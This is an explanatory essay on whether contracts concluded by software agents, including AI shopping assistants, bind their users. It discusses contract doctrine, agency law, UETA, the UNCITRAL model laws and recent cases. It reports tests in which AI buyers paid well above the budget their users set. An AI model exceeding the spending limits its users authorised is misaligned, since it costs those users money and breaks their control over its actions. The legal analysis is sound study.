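# Are contracts made by software binding? The electronic agent contracting problem

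## What a contract requires, and why software makes it a problem

United States statutes define an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means that acts or responds without review by an individual. The definition does not require artificial intelligence. It covers a warehouse system that reorders stock overnight as well as an AI model that shops on request. The electronic agent contracting problem is whether the agreements these programs make bind the people and companies that use them, and on what legal theory. The "user" is the person or company for whom the software acts, and the "counterparty" is the other party to the deal. The word "agent" can mislead, because lawyers also use it for someone with legal power to act for another, and whether software can be an agent in that sense is part of the dispute.

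Samir Chopra (2010), in *Rights For Autonomous Artificial Agents?*, gives a simple example of the problem, in which a shopping program negotiates with a website's program and buys something. Most people would say that the shopper and the company now have a binding contract, and ordinarily both want one, since the shopper wants the goods and the company wants the money. It is harder to explain why the contract exists. The explanation matters when one side wants to get out of the contract, because it affects which side can.

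### The requirements and the three difficulties

Chopra takes the requirements of a contract from *Halsbury's Laws of England*, a standard encyclopedia of English law. There must be at least two separate parties. They must agree on the same thing, which lawyers traditionally called a *consensus ad idem* or meeting of minds. They must intend their promises to have legal force, so a casual promise to a friend does not count. Each side must also give consideration, meaning something of value in return for the other's promise.

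In an earlier paper, *Artificial Agents* (2004), Chopra and White identified three difficulties that follow from these requirements. First, a program is not a legal person, meaning an entity that can hold rights and duties, own property, and sue and be sued in its own name. The law has given that status to many non-human things, including companies and, in English admiralty law, ships, but not to software. So only the buyer and the seller can be parties, even though neither of them did the agreeing. Second, the user may not know the terms, which makes it awkward to say that the user agreed to them. Third, a user who has never heard of a particular deal can hardly have intended to be legally bound by it.

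Consideration causes less trouble. Once the seller has shipped and the buyer has paid, each has plainly given something up.

Allen and Widdison (1996) illustrate the difficulties with an example in *Can Computers Make Contracts?*. A buyer contacts a widget seller's computer. The buyer and seller have never dealt with each other before. The computer checks the stock and calculates a price, using a formula it developed itself from knowledge it acquired itself. The buyer orders at that price, and the computer accepts the order, dispatches the goods and debits the buyer's bank account. The seller never learns of the transaction.

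Lawyers usually test for agreement by looking for an offer and an acceptance. On Allen and Widdison's analysis, putting the computer online is probably only an invitation to do business, like a shop display, and quoting a price is probably only giving information. The buyer's order is then the offer, and the computer's reply is the acceptance that closes the deal. The difficulty is deciding whose intention that reply expresses. If it is the computer's alone, there has been no meeting of minds between the parties, because the computer is not a party. If it is the seller's, someone has to explain how the seller intended a sale that the seller knew nothing about. It might also be the seller's intention as stored in the program, but the program set this price by a method that the seller did not write.

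The requirement that the parties intend to create legal relations raises the same problem, but courts reduce it in commercial dealings by presuming that intention. A party who denies it has a heavy burden of proof. Allen and Widdison thought the presumption could satisfy the requirement in most deals between businesses. Extending it to consumers would require a significant change in doctrine.

### Vending machines and software that chooses terms

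Vending machines are rarely seen as a problem for contract law, even though the owner doesn't know about each particular sale. The owner chose the drinks and set the price, and the machine only carries out those choices. Contract law does not require the intention to exist at the moment of sale, so an earlier decision built into the machine is enough.

The same reasoning applies to a good deal of software. A website that sells a listed item at a listed price is a vending machine with a larger stock, a comparison Chopra and White also make. Allen and Widdison add the example of a computer programmed to accept any offer for widgets at or above a certain price, which only a human can change. Its stored program can fairly count as the trader's own intention. Automatic bidding on eBay leaves slightly more to the software. The user picks the item and a maximum price, and the software decides how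 much to bid within that limit. The user does not know the final price in advance but has already accepted any price up to the maximum.

Early business-to-business ordering systems avoided the question by relying on a contract between humans. Before their computers began trading, companies signed an "interchange agreement" that set the legal framework for the automated orders. If they had doubts about an order, they could refer to that agreement.

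All three difficulties arise in full when no human has set the terms and no earlier agreement covers the deal. Allen and Widdison concluded that neither American nor English law, as it stood in 1996, would uphold every such transaction. They did not think this was a sensible result. The buyer of the widgets may not know whether the seller's computer follows a price list or a formula it devised itself, and would have consented to the purchase either way. Both traders may be happy with the terms, and neither would benefit from a rule that made the contract's validity depend on how the seller's software works.

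Their description of the technology is dated in one respect. They located the problem in machines that rewrite their own instructions, but a present-day shopping assistant raises it even if it does not do that between purchases. Someone who types "find me a decent phone for under $500" leaves the software to settle the model, the shop, the price and the returns policy. The problem for contract law is that the user did not settle these terms beforehand, whether or not the program learned anything along the way. This can be true of both parties, and the law firm Browne Jacobson, in *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law*, points to deals between two AI systems in which neither party has actual knowledge of what has been agreed.

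### The objective theory, and acting autonomously or erratically

Under the objective theory of contract, courts mostly judge agreement and intention by how a party's words and conduct reasonably appear, not by the party's private thoughts. The classic English case is *Smith v. Hughes*, a dispute over oats that the buyer thought were old but were in fact new. The court said the sale could still be valid. Justice Blackburn, quoted in *The "Common Will" of Offer and Acceptance*, explained that someone who behaves so that "a reasonable man would believe that he was assenting" is bound as if he had meant to agree. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, the standard American case, Zehmer signed a contract to sell a farm and later claimed he had been bluffing while drunk. The court enforced the sale because it looked to his "outward expression" and not his secret intention.

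The theory is partly subjective. Hoffman, in *Agentic...Zombies?* (2026), notes that the rule in *Lucy* requires both that a reasonable person would take the words as making a contract and that the party seeking to enforce it actually believed they did.

The objective theory is plainly useful for software because it shifts attention from what the user knew to what the counterparty could reasonably believe. It also fits the familiar result that a person who signs a contract without reading it normally has to honour it. Allen and Widdison saw the appeal of comparing the user of an electronic agent to that person, but they also saw that the comparison is limited because the user, unlike the signer, may not even know that a contract is being made.

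How far the theory extends therefore depends on what a counterparty may infer from the fact that someone has set a program running. One view in the literature was that a counterparty cannot infer assent when a device makes offers in a way its user did not know about or predict. Chopra and White thought this view confused the user's lack of knowledge with unpredictability. An autonomous program acts, almost by definition, without its user knowing about the specific transaction, but it can still be predictable. A good employee makes decisions all day without asking and still stays within well-understood limits. When a program does the same, a reasonable person can take the user to assent to the result. The inference fails if the program behaves erratically, because a reasonable person would then no longer conclude that the user assented to the terms merely by switching the software on.

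This is a better line than one drawn at autonomy, which would invalidate many deals that everyone is content with, but it is less clear where it falls in practice, since the same behaviour can look erratic to one party and ordinary to the other. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, in *Agentic commerce can the law of contract adapt*, reports tests in which AI buyers were to purchase phones within a budget. About 10% of the time they paid substantially more than the user's maximum, and with a mid-range budget the figure rose towards 20%. Some paid above the retail price. A user who set a limit of $500 would see the purchase of a $700 phone as a malfunction, but a shop that lists the phone at $700 and doesn't know the limit would see an ordinary sale. Chopra and White's test depends on how the deal would appear to a reasonable counterparty, so the user would probably be bound by that purchase.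 A price far above retail is a harder case, because the shop may have reason to suspect that something has gone wrong.

### Attribution and agency law

A separate step, which lawyers call attribution, is to treat what the software did as the act of a particular person. People don't notice this step with a telephone or fax machine, because a human composed the message. When an electronic agent picked the terms, some rule has to attribute the act to the user. A legislature can enact such a rule, and Hoffman reads the electronic transactions statute in force in 49 US states as doing this. Chopra and White doubted that the objective theory should be used for attribution at all, since the law already has a dedicated set of rules for human intermediaries.

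Those rules are agency law, which determines when one party's acts on behalf of another bind that other. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), an influential summary of the American rules, defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the principal, shows assent to another, the agent, acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents to do so. The relationship is fiduciary, which means that the agent owes the principal loyalty. An agent in this sense, a legal agent, can make a contract that binds the principal without becoming a party to it, which is how companies buy things.

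A legal agent's authority, which can be actual or apparent, determines what the agent can bind the principal to. Actual authority is the power the principal has given the agent. Under the Restatement, it depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. Apparent authority is the power the principal has led the counterparty to believe the agent has. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that both require a reasonable belief that traces back to the principal. The agent must hold that belief for actual authority, and the counterparty must hold it for apparent authority.

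Suppose a company makes someone its purchasing manager and privately tells her to spend no more than $5,000 on any order. She orders $8,000 of timber from a supplier who knows her title but not the limit. She had no actual authority for that order. If purchasing managers commonly place orders of that size, she had apparent authority, and the company must pay. If the supplier had known about the limit, it could not reasonably have believed she had authority, and the company could refuse to pay. Her disobedience is a matter between her and the company. The example of the phone bought for $700 despite a $500 limit has much the same structure, which helps explain why agency law appeals to people who write about software.

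### The debate since 1996

Allen and Widdison wrote when online shopping barely existed. They asked whether the law should treat the computer as a person, treat it as a mere machine, or adjust the doctrine of intention, and later writers have framed the question in much the same way. In *Spirits in the Material World* (1999), Kerr examined how a legislature might cure the formal defects in agreements that software negotiates without human review. Bellia's *Contracting with Electronic Agents* followed in 2001. Chopra and White argued in a 2004 paper that the law could account for software's contracts without making software a legal person. They developed their own solution, which borrows from agency law, through their 2011 book, *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*. They expected the simpler view of software as a tool to last for some time, on grounds of "convenience and justice",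 but to become harder to maintain as programs grew more capable.

For years the problem was mostly theoretical. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) calls AI systems that make monetary or contractual commitments without human review "Transactional Agents", and such systems have since reached ordinary consumers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reports that by early 2026 OpenAI had added a checkout to its chatbot, Perplexity offered something similar to paying users, and Amazon's "Buy For Me" feature was passing customers' payment and address details to outside merchants to complete purchases. Google and others were building shared protocols for payments by AI agents. Many of these products still asked the user to confirm before buying, and a contract raises few of the old difficulties when the user has seen the price and pressed a button.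 But the confirmation step also removes some of the convenience that the products promise. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites estimates of a market worth more than $400 billion and describes legal scholars' fears of "rogue commerce".

There are two main answers. In the first, the software is its user's instrument, and whatever it does counts as the user's own act. In the second, which Chopra and White defend, the software is a legal agent that binds its user only within the limits of its authority. A sceptical minority rejects the premise both share. Toomey (2026), in *Zombies, AI, and the "Objective" Theory of Contracts*, argues that the law has no reason to enforce the output of language models when that output has no connection to anyone's intent. Mik (2025), in *Artificial intention, unintended contracts*, complains that legal scholarship revives the idea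 every couple of years, whenever headlines announce that human-level AI is about to arrive.

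## The first answer: software is its user's instrument

On the first answer, a company that uses a program to make contracts is in the same position as a company that sends a fax. The program is a means of dealing with other people, and whatever it agrees to counts as the user's own agreement. Suppose a café's ordering program negotiates overnight with a coffee roaster's sales program and agrees to buy 200 kilograms of beans at a price the two programs settled. Nobody at either business sees the terms until morning. On this view, the café has bought the beans, just as if its owner had agreed to the terms in person.

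The best argument for this rule is that it puts the risk on the party better able to control it. The café chose the program, decided how much it could spend and stood to gain from cheap beans. The roaster could not look inside the program or tell whether the order came from a fixed formula, a language model or the owner typing. If the sale's validity depended on that, the roaster would have to investigate every customer's software before shipping anything. Holding the user to the deal lets the roaster ship without investigating, and it leaves losses from bad software with the café, which can replace the program, lower its spending limit or insist on approving large orders.

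The rule also means courts need not decide whether a program understands anything, or where automatic behaviour ends and autonomous behaviour begins. Courts are badly placed to answer these questions. The rule treats a vending machine and a language model the same way, so better AI does not by itself unsettle the law. But it is strict, and critics complain that users have less room to escape a deal than employers of human agents do.

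The US federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit took something like this view as early as 1972, in *State Farm v. Bockhorst*. A driver had an accident after his car insurance had lapsed. He paid late, and State Farm's computer reinstated the policy from a date before the accident. State Farm blamed the computer and tried to avoid the claim. The court wrote, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," and held the company to the reinstatement.

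The decision is narrower than that line suggests. The judges traced the reinstatement to errors by State Farm's own staff and agents, and they assumed that a computer does only what its programmers direct. State Farm had also written the policy, so the computer had not chosen any terms. A language model can agree to a bad price without any employee having made an identifiable mistake. In that case, a court today might well reach the same result, but it would have to rely on the argument about risk.

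### Standing offers and outward appearances

The instrument theory still needs to explain how the user agreed. One possibility is that the user made a standing offer, which anyone can accept. In the English case *Carlill v. Carbolic Smoke Ball Co.* (1893), a company advertised £100 to anyone who used its smoke ball as directed and still caught influenza. Mrs Carlill did so, and the court made the company pay, although the company had never heard of her. Lord Denning applied similar reasoning to machines in *Thornton v. Shoe Lane Parking* (1971). On his analysis, the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by holding it out as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by paying. The owner forms the intention in advance, and it covers every later customer. By the same reasoning, someone who puts a program online offers to deal with anyone on the terms the program gives them.

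This works well while a human fixes the terms, as the smoke ball company fixed the £100. Critics find it strained once the software sets them. The café would have to be offering to accept whatever its program agrees to, and no roaster ever receives an offer in those words. A defender can reply that contracts often leave a price to an outside mechanism, such as a valuer or a market index, and that the program is another such mechanism. But the parties usually name the valuer in a contract they have already made, and the café and the roaster had no earlier contract. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Allen and Widdison's analysis of online selling, in which the customer makes the offer and the seller's program accepts it.

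The objective theory avoids these problems because it does not need an earlier offer. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, whom Hoffman quotes, said that a contract depends on "the agreement of two sets of external signs". If the café's program sent a message that looks like an acceptance, the roaster can treat it as one. But each sign must be attributable to a party. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, nobody doubted that Zehmer had signed the paper, and the court only had to decide what his signature meant. The objective theory can establish how a reasonable roaster would understand the program's message, but attributing that message to the café requires another rule.

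The theory has a further limit when both sides use software. The rule in *Lucy* also requires the party enforcing the contract to have believed it was real, and nobody at the roaster had any belief about the coffee deal on the night it was made. The roaster's owner presumably believed that orders arriving through the system were generally real. That is probably enough, though it means treating a general belief as a belief about a particular deal.

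Zhai (2026), in *Autonomous systems*, argues that no new law is needed because existing contract doctrine is flexible enough to handle the legal status of autonomous systems, the validity of the contracts they form and their unexpected outputs. That is plausible for a deal like the café's, which few courts would want to strike down. But traders want to know beforehand that a court will stretch the doctrine in their favour, and legislatures have tried to give them that assurance.

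### The American statutes

A statute on this subject can protect a contract's validity by ruling out the argument that a deal fails because no human reviewed it. Separately, it can attribute the program's act to a particular person. A valid contract is of little use to the roaster unless some rule identifies the café as the buyer.

The main American text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a template statute written by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws and enacted by 49 states. Under Section 14, electronic agents can form a contract by interacting with each other "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. The section also covers a person dealing with a program, such as a customer who clicks through a bookseller's website. According to the official comment, the necessary intention "flows from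 the programing and use of the machine". The café therefore cannot escape the contract by proving that nobody there knew about the beans. Section 14 leaves the content of the deal to ordinary contract law.

The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, which is in force in that state, repeats the template's three rules word for word. Courts use the official comments as guidance, but the comments have less authority than the section itself because legislatures generally enact only the text.

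UETA's drafters put much of the instrument theory in the comments rather than in the definition of an electronic agent. The definition requires only that a program act or respond without human review. The comment adds that such a program is a tool, and that its user is generally responsible for the results because a tool has no will of its own. The drafters had in mind programs that stay within preset limits, but, citing Allen and Widdison, they foresaw software able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically" and suggested that courts could interpret the definition accordingly. They did not explain what should follow if courts did. The definition easily fits a present-day shopping assistant, since nothing in it depends on how the program works. A court that wanted to treat such an assistant as more than a tool would find some support in the comment but very little in the text.

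Under Section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person", and the comment explains that a person's acts include those of their electronic agent. In one of the comment's illustrations, which resembles the café example, a company's computer is programmed to order goods when it receives certain inventory information. The purchase order it issues is attributable to the company.

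The drafters were less definite about attribution than this illustration suggests. They wrote in the preface that machines' actions bind the people who use them, but also that the Act leaves attribution to other law. These statements are compatible if UETA only bars treating the machine as the responsible party, and other law identifies the human or company behind it. Identifying that party is easy when the café runs its own program, but harder when an AI company runs the program on its own servers for thousands of customers. Hoffman reads section 14 as an attribution rule, which the comments support better than the section's text does.

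The federal Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000, known as E-SIGN, explicitly separates validity from attribution. Section 101(h) prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because electronic agents took part in making it, if their actions are "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Hoffman treats E-SIGN and UETA as having the same effect, which is true for validity, but E-SIGN gives no test for attribution. It protects the roaster's contract only if another rule attributes the program's order to the café. E-SIGN's provision matters most in New York, the only state that has not enacted UETA.

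### The United Nations texts

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts treaties and model statutes for countries to adopt. Its 2005 Electronic Communications Convention applies to business contracts between parties in different countries and excludes consumer purchases. Under Article 12, a contract between an automated system and a person, or between automated systems, is not invalid merely because no human reviewed each of the systems' actions or the resulting contract. The article does not attribute the contract to anyone, but the Convention's explanatory note treats a computer's messages as coming from the entity on whose behalf the computer operates.

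UNCITRAL went further in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, published with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). Article 5 restates the validity rule and extends it to individual actions, such as an automated system's rejection of an insurance claim. Article 7 covers attribution, which the guide defines narrowly as identifying the person "behind" an output so that nobody attributes the output to the system itself.

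Paragraph 1 gives priority to any procedure the parties have agreed on. The café and the roaster might have signed a framework contract, or both might have accepted the rules of a trading platform. If the contract or the rules determine whose act an order counts as, they govern between the two businesses.

Paragraph 2 applies when there is no such agreement, and attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". According to the guide, this is the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its operating limits, who benefited, the nature of the contract and trade practices. The user need not know the individual steps the system took.

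Paragraph 2 is most useful when the café rents its ordering program from a software company. UNCITRAL wrote its earlier texts on the assumption that traders programmed or operated their own systems, or had someone do it on their behalf. Under paragraph 2, the café, not the software company running the servers, is the buyer of the beans because it used the system to buy them. The café keeps any claim it has against the software company. Agency law also still applies, and can bind the café to the result when an employee uses the program to order for it.

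Paragraph 3 prevents the café from denying attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected. If the program paid twice the usual price, the order would still be attributed to the café. Other rules, including the law of mistake and an optional article on unexpected actions, determine whether the café could then get out of the contract. More generally, paragraph 4 leaves the legal consequences of attribution to other law.

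The drafters avoided the word "autonomous" for systems and the word "decision" for their outputs, because both might imply an independent will. The instrument theory still leaves questions about the user's mental state, since some contract rules depend on what a party knew or intended. The drafters considered a provision for determining this from the system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation, but they dropped the idea and left the matter to judges.

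The Model Law has no force until a legislature adopts it, and apparently none has. The status table UNCITRAL (2026) issued on 1 September has no column for it. By contrast, more than 90 countries have enacted UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a new template meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt UNCITRAL's later texts, so enactments may follow.

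### *Amazon v. Perplexity*: the user or the developer

Courts have rarely had to choose between the user of an AI agent and the company that runs it. The most prominent decision so far concerns a computer-access statute, not a contract. The case involves Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, with an optional Assistant that can shop on Amazon at the user's direction. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

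Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. On 9 March 2026 the trial court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access and that permission from Amazon's customers made no difference.

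According to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia, a judge at the appeal hearing asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August 2026 because it thought the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, and its decision did not depend on whether an AI agent can have intent. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court describing the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", however advanced it might be. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users of such browsers to criminal liability.

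Paragraph 2 of the Model Law makes the same choice of the user over the company running the software. But the ruling is weak authority for contract disputes. The court was only estimating Amazon's chances of success at an early stage, and it sent the case back for further proceedings. It relied on the fact that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, so a shopping service that visits stores from its own servers might get a different result. The court expressly declined to set general legal rules for AI agents or to decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs.

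The ruling may also be bad for users, because a user who counts as the visitor to the site may be held responsible for breaking its rules. The court noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what users' legal position is if Perplexity is not responsible.

### The objection that nobody agreed

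Toomey rejects the assumption beneath all these rules. He imagines one language model offering 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and another accepting. This looks like agreement to an observer, so on a strict reading of the objective theory there is a contract. Toomey considers that result absurd and concludes that the strict reading is wrong.

He has two reasons, which Hoffman summarises. First, the text may not mean anything. If clouds happened to form a sentence, nobody would have communicated anything, and the same may be true of a language model's output. Second, the usual reasons for enforcing contracts, such as respecting people's choices and protecting those who rely on promises, all depend on the mental states of persons. Toomey prefers to follow the legal scholar Larry Solan in treating the objective theory as a rule of evidence. Courts look at outward signs because private intentions are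 hard to prove and easy to lie about. Zehmer lost because the court could not safely trust his later claim that he had been bluffing. On this view, outward signs are not evidence of agreement if there was never a mind behind them.

Hoffman accepts most of this as theory but disputes its consequences. He first replies that legislatures have already settled the matter. Under UETA, a contract does not require any individual to have known of the deal, and Hoffman observes that Toomey's conclusion implies that 49 state legislatures got it wrong. This is convincing as a description of American law, at least on validity, but less so as an answer to Toomey, who regards the statutory attribution as a fiction and wants to know what justifies it. Hoffman suggests that the fiction is justified because it settles which human is responsible for an automated deal.

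Toomey accepts that two people can agree in advance to be bound by a program's output, in which case the law enforces their agreement and not the program's. He uses this to account for algorithmic trading. Hoffman's second reply is that Toomey only assumes real cases will fit this pattern. In one of his examples, a company gives a purchasing program broad authority, and over a weekend it completes 12,000 transactions with hundreds of suppliers. Because of a configuration error, it accepts a clause that makes the company cover suppliers' losses. On Monday the staff accept the goods and pay the invoices as usual. The company authorised the program, but nobody there agreed to that clause, and the example includes no earlier agreement with the suppliers to accept whatever the program produced. The café and the roaster are in much the same position.

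Hoffman also thinks there are good reasons to enforce such deals. A supplier may already have shipped the goods, and proving real agreement behind every automated transaction would be expensive for everyone. If "my agent did it, not me" were a defence, companies would also deploy their software more aggressively and disclaim the results. These reasons answer Toomey in his own terms, because they concern people. The roaster who ships 200 kilograms of coffee has relied on the order, whether or not the café's program understood it.

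Toomey's objection still seems right about two models exchanging text with no user behind either of them, and Hoffman agrees that the law should not enforce those exchanges. The objection also weakens the case for enforcement when nobody has relied on the deal yet. If the café cancels before anyone at the roaster has read the order or set aside any beans, UETA still allows a contract, but the remaining reasons for enforcing it are certainty and administrative convenience.

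The objection troubles the instrument theory most in cases like the weekend purchases, where a user authorised the program but not the transaction. If outward signs matter as evidence of what people agreed to, then switching on a purchasing program is good evidence of agreement to ordinary purchases, but much weaker evidence of agreement to an unusual clause that nobody at the company would have accepted. The instrument theory attributes the purchases and the clause to the user in the same way.

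## The second answer: software is a legal agent

Agency law could treat the weekend's purchases and the clause about suppliers' losses differently. A company must honour the ordinary orders of an employee in charge of purchasing, but not a commitment outside her actual and apparent authority. Chopra and White, a philosopher and a lawyer, wanted courts to treat software the same way. They argued that a program can be the legal agent of the person who uses it, and that its contracts bind that person only within the limits of its authority. In *Artificial Agents and the Contracting Problem*, a 2009 article that preceded their book, they called this "a limited form of legal agency" and thought it the best solution on both legal and economic grounds.

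Chopra and White begin their argument with the strictness of the instrument theory. In 2004, they thought this strictness had gone largely unnoticed because the programs of the time had so little freedom. They expected that as programs gained more freedom, it would in some cases be both unjust and inefficient to leave the user with the losses from a program's erratic behaviour.

The 2009 article also argues that someone who gives an agent authority accepts that the agent may take decisions that the principal "would not have taken". *Artificial Intelligence and Agents* (Seng and Tan, 2021) quotes this passage in order to criticise it. The café's owner, had she been awake, might have held out for a lower price or tried another roaster. If she had sent an employee to negotiate, she could not escape the deal on that ground, because she would have left the choice to the employee. Agency law has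 rules for such choices. The comparison with a fax machine offers no guidance on them, because a fax machine makes no choices.

### Reading a program's authority

Chopra and White define a program's authority as the range of contracts it has both the means and the instructions or permission to conclude. Suppose the café's owner tells her program to keep the shop stocked with beans, caps the price at $20 a kilo, and connects the program to three roasters' ordering systems and the company's bank card. An order for beans from one of those roasters at $18 is within the program's authority and binds the café, even if the owner never hears of it. An order for an espresso machine is outside that authority because, although the card would cover the cost, nobody gave the program permission to buy machines.

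Treating the software as a legal agent also deals with the difficulties over the ordinary requirements of a contract. The parties are the café and the roaster, because a legal agent does not become a party to the contracts it makes for someone else. The owner's agreement and intention lie in her decision to authorize the program, so it no longer matters that she didn't know about the particular order.

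Defining authority in this way is practical because a court can read a program's settings, prompt and account permissions. It would struggle to apply the usual test of actual authority, which depends on what the agent reasonably believes its principal wants. The method works well for a price cap but less well for an instruction such as "find me a decent phone", because the user leaves most of the limits on that request unstated.

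Apparent authority can bind the user to a contract that the user's instructions did not allow. If the café had let the program buy equipment from the same dealer for months, and had always paid, the dealer could reasonably believe that the program was allowed to order an espresso machine. The café would have to pay for it, like the company whose purchasing manager ignored a private spending limit.

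### Consent and understanding

One objection is that agency depends on consent, and a program cannot legally consent because it is not a person. Chopra and White reply that Roman law did not recognise slaves as legal persons, yet allowed them to make contracts on behalf of their masters. A legal system can therefore let someone bind others without giving him rights of his own. The example shows that lawmakers could adopt such a rule for software, but not that English or American courts already have one. Slaves were also human beings who understood what a bargain was, so the analogy doesn't answer the objection that software understands nothing.

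Chopra and White answer that complaint by proposing to judge a program by its performance. They compare the program behind a shopping website with the telephone clerk it replaced. If the program sends the buyer the correct details and updates the seller's records, it has done what would lead anyone to say the clerk intended a sale, and probably more reliably than the clerk did. They rely on the "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for explaining and predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. People take this stance towards a chess computer when they say it wants to protect its queen. Chopra and White could not see how else a court would make sense of a complex program. Sartor (2009) also adopts the stance in *Cognitive automata and the law* and concludes that legal rules designed for humans can apply to software that has no rights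 or duties of its own.

At a 2012 online symposium on the book, the law professor Kenneth Anderson asked whether the stance was only a useful device or a claim about what intentions really are. Chopra says in *Report on Concurring Opinions Symposium on Artificial Agents* that he and White meant both. The legal argument works even if the stance is only a useful device, because a court can decide whether a program's message was an acceptance by looking at how the program behaved, much as it would under the objective theory. This does not answer Toomey, since treating a program as if it intended a sale is not a reason to enforce the sale. But the agency account allows another possible reply to him, which is that a person really did decide to give the program its authority.

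Another objection is that some legal systems require a contract between principal and agent, and a program cannot make one. Chopra and White answer that Anglo-American law requires no such contract, only that the principal is willing for the agent to bind him. Countries that do require a contract would have to change the rule or consider making software a legal person. This answer is incomplete because the American definition of agency still requires the agent to consent, and a program that runs because someone switched it on has not consented in any ordinary sense.

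Chopra and White concede more on mental capacity. A legal agent does not need the capacity to make contracts for itself, so a child can make a contract for an adult that she could not make for herself. But the agent must be of sound mind, which means understanding the nature of the act. They accept that courts or legislatures would have to adapt this rule for software without human-like intelligence, so their theory is partly a proposal for reform.

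Seng and Tan likewise argue that the child can act for her parent only because she understands what she is doing, so her case is no precedent for software that lacks that understanding. They also argued that AI systems were too narrow to count as autonomous, since none could handle an arbitrarily wide variety of tasks. That was a fair description in 2021, but it is now badly out of date. A present-day language model can explain a contract of sale better than many clerks, and would easily pass a test based on performance. Seng and Tan also argue that software has no subjective experience and no sense of the fidelity an agent owes. That argument does not depend on how capable the software is.

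### Software that could be sued

Treating a program as a legal agent does not make it a legal person, and Chopra and White did not think contracts required it to be one. Their publisher describes the 2011 book as "arguing for the legal personhood of an artificial agent", which overstates their proposal. Chopra, in *Artificial Agents and the Law* (2012), complained that reviewers had concentrated on the speculative final chapter and neglected the modest changes he and White wanted first. In that chapter they argue that software could in principle qualify as a legal person, and that the law will probably recognise it as one when it plays a rich enough role in social and economic life. Until then, Chopra thought, legal agency could achieve the same results in contract cases.

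The case for personhood comes from a gap in the agency solution. When a human agent exceeds her authority and the principal rejects the deal, the counterparty can usually sue the agent, because by acting for the principal she implicitly promised that she had authority. If the café rejects the espresso machine and had done nothing to suggest that the program could buy one, the dealer has no agent to sue. Making the program a legal person would give the dealer a defendant. Chopra and White saw little value in this, since traders seldom rely on that implied promise.

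A program would also need assets before it was worth suing. Chopra and White suggested that it might earn wages from the people it works for. In 2017 the European Parliament proposed legal status for the most sophisticated robots, along with registration and compulsory insurance. Insurance is a more realistic source of money than wages, but the law could require the user to buy it without changing the program's legal status.

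The defendant would also be hard to identify. Several copies of a program in constant communication could count as one entity or as many. Chopra and White discuss a "Turing register" of programs and their principals, similar to a companies register, though its costs might exceed its benefits. Seng and Tan add that a single program may consist of several others. They also ask who would ultimately pay. If the claim passes to the program's owner, and the owner is the user, the user becomes both principal and agent. If it passes to the developer, every software company becomes an agent in its customers' purchases.

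In *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* (2020), Powell favours personhood and describes an indirect route to it. The law professor Shawn Bayern proposed putting software in control of a limited liability company that has no human members. The company is already a legal person, so it can own property and a creditor can sue it. This solves the identity problem, because the company is registered even if the software is not. But the company may have no money, and state legislatures could easily amend their statutes to prevent the arrangement.

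The idea that software might answer for itself came up in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). A chatbot on the airline's website told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada denied liability for the chatbot's information, and British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this. Mik explains in a Jotwell review, *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), that the tribunal regarded the chatbot as part of the website.

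The customer won a claim of negligent misrepresentation, so the ruling was not about contract law. It is consistent with Chopra and White's theory, since an airline would normally be liable if a human representative gave the same advice. But the case shows one danger of giving programs legal personhood, which is that a company might blame a program that has no money to pay damages.

### The Restatement and DeMott

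The *Restatement of Agency (Third)* rejects the idea that software can be a legal agent. Under comment e to section 1.04, a principal or agent must be a person, meaning something that can hold legal rights and owe legal duties. The comment describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Seng and Tan give the example of a man who trains his dog to fetch beer from a local shop and pays the shop later. He has to pay because he used the dog to buy the beer, and this is true without treating the dog as his agent. Under another comment, a child who shops online with a parent's permission can be the parent's agent, but the computer she uses cannot.

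Powell points out that the comment describes programs as instrumentalities only "at present". Powell thinks the drafters had in mind automated programs in structured settings, and that systems able to handle unplanned events deserve different treatment. The qualification leaves room for change, but the comment's test is legal capacity. However capable a program becomes, it would have rights and duties only if a legislature or court conferred them.

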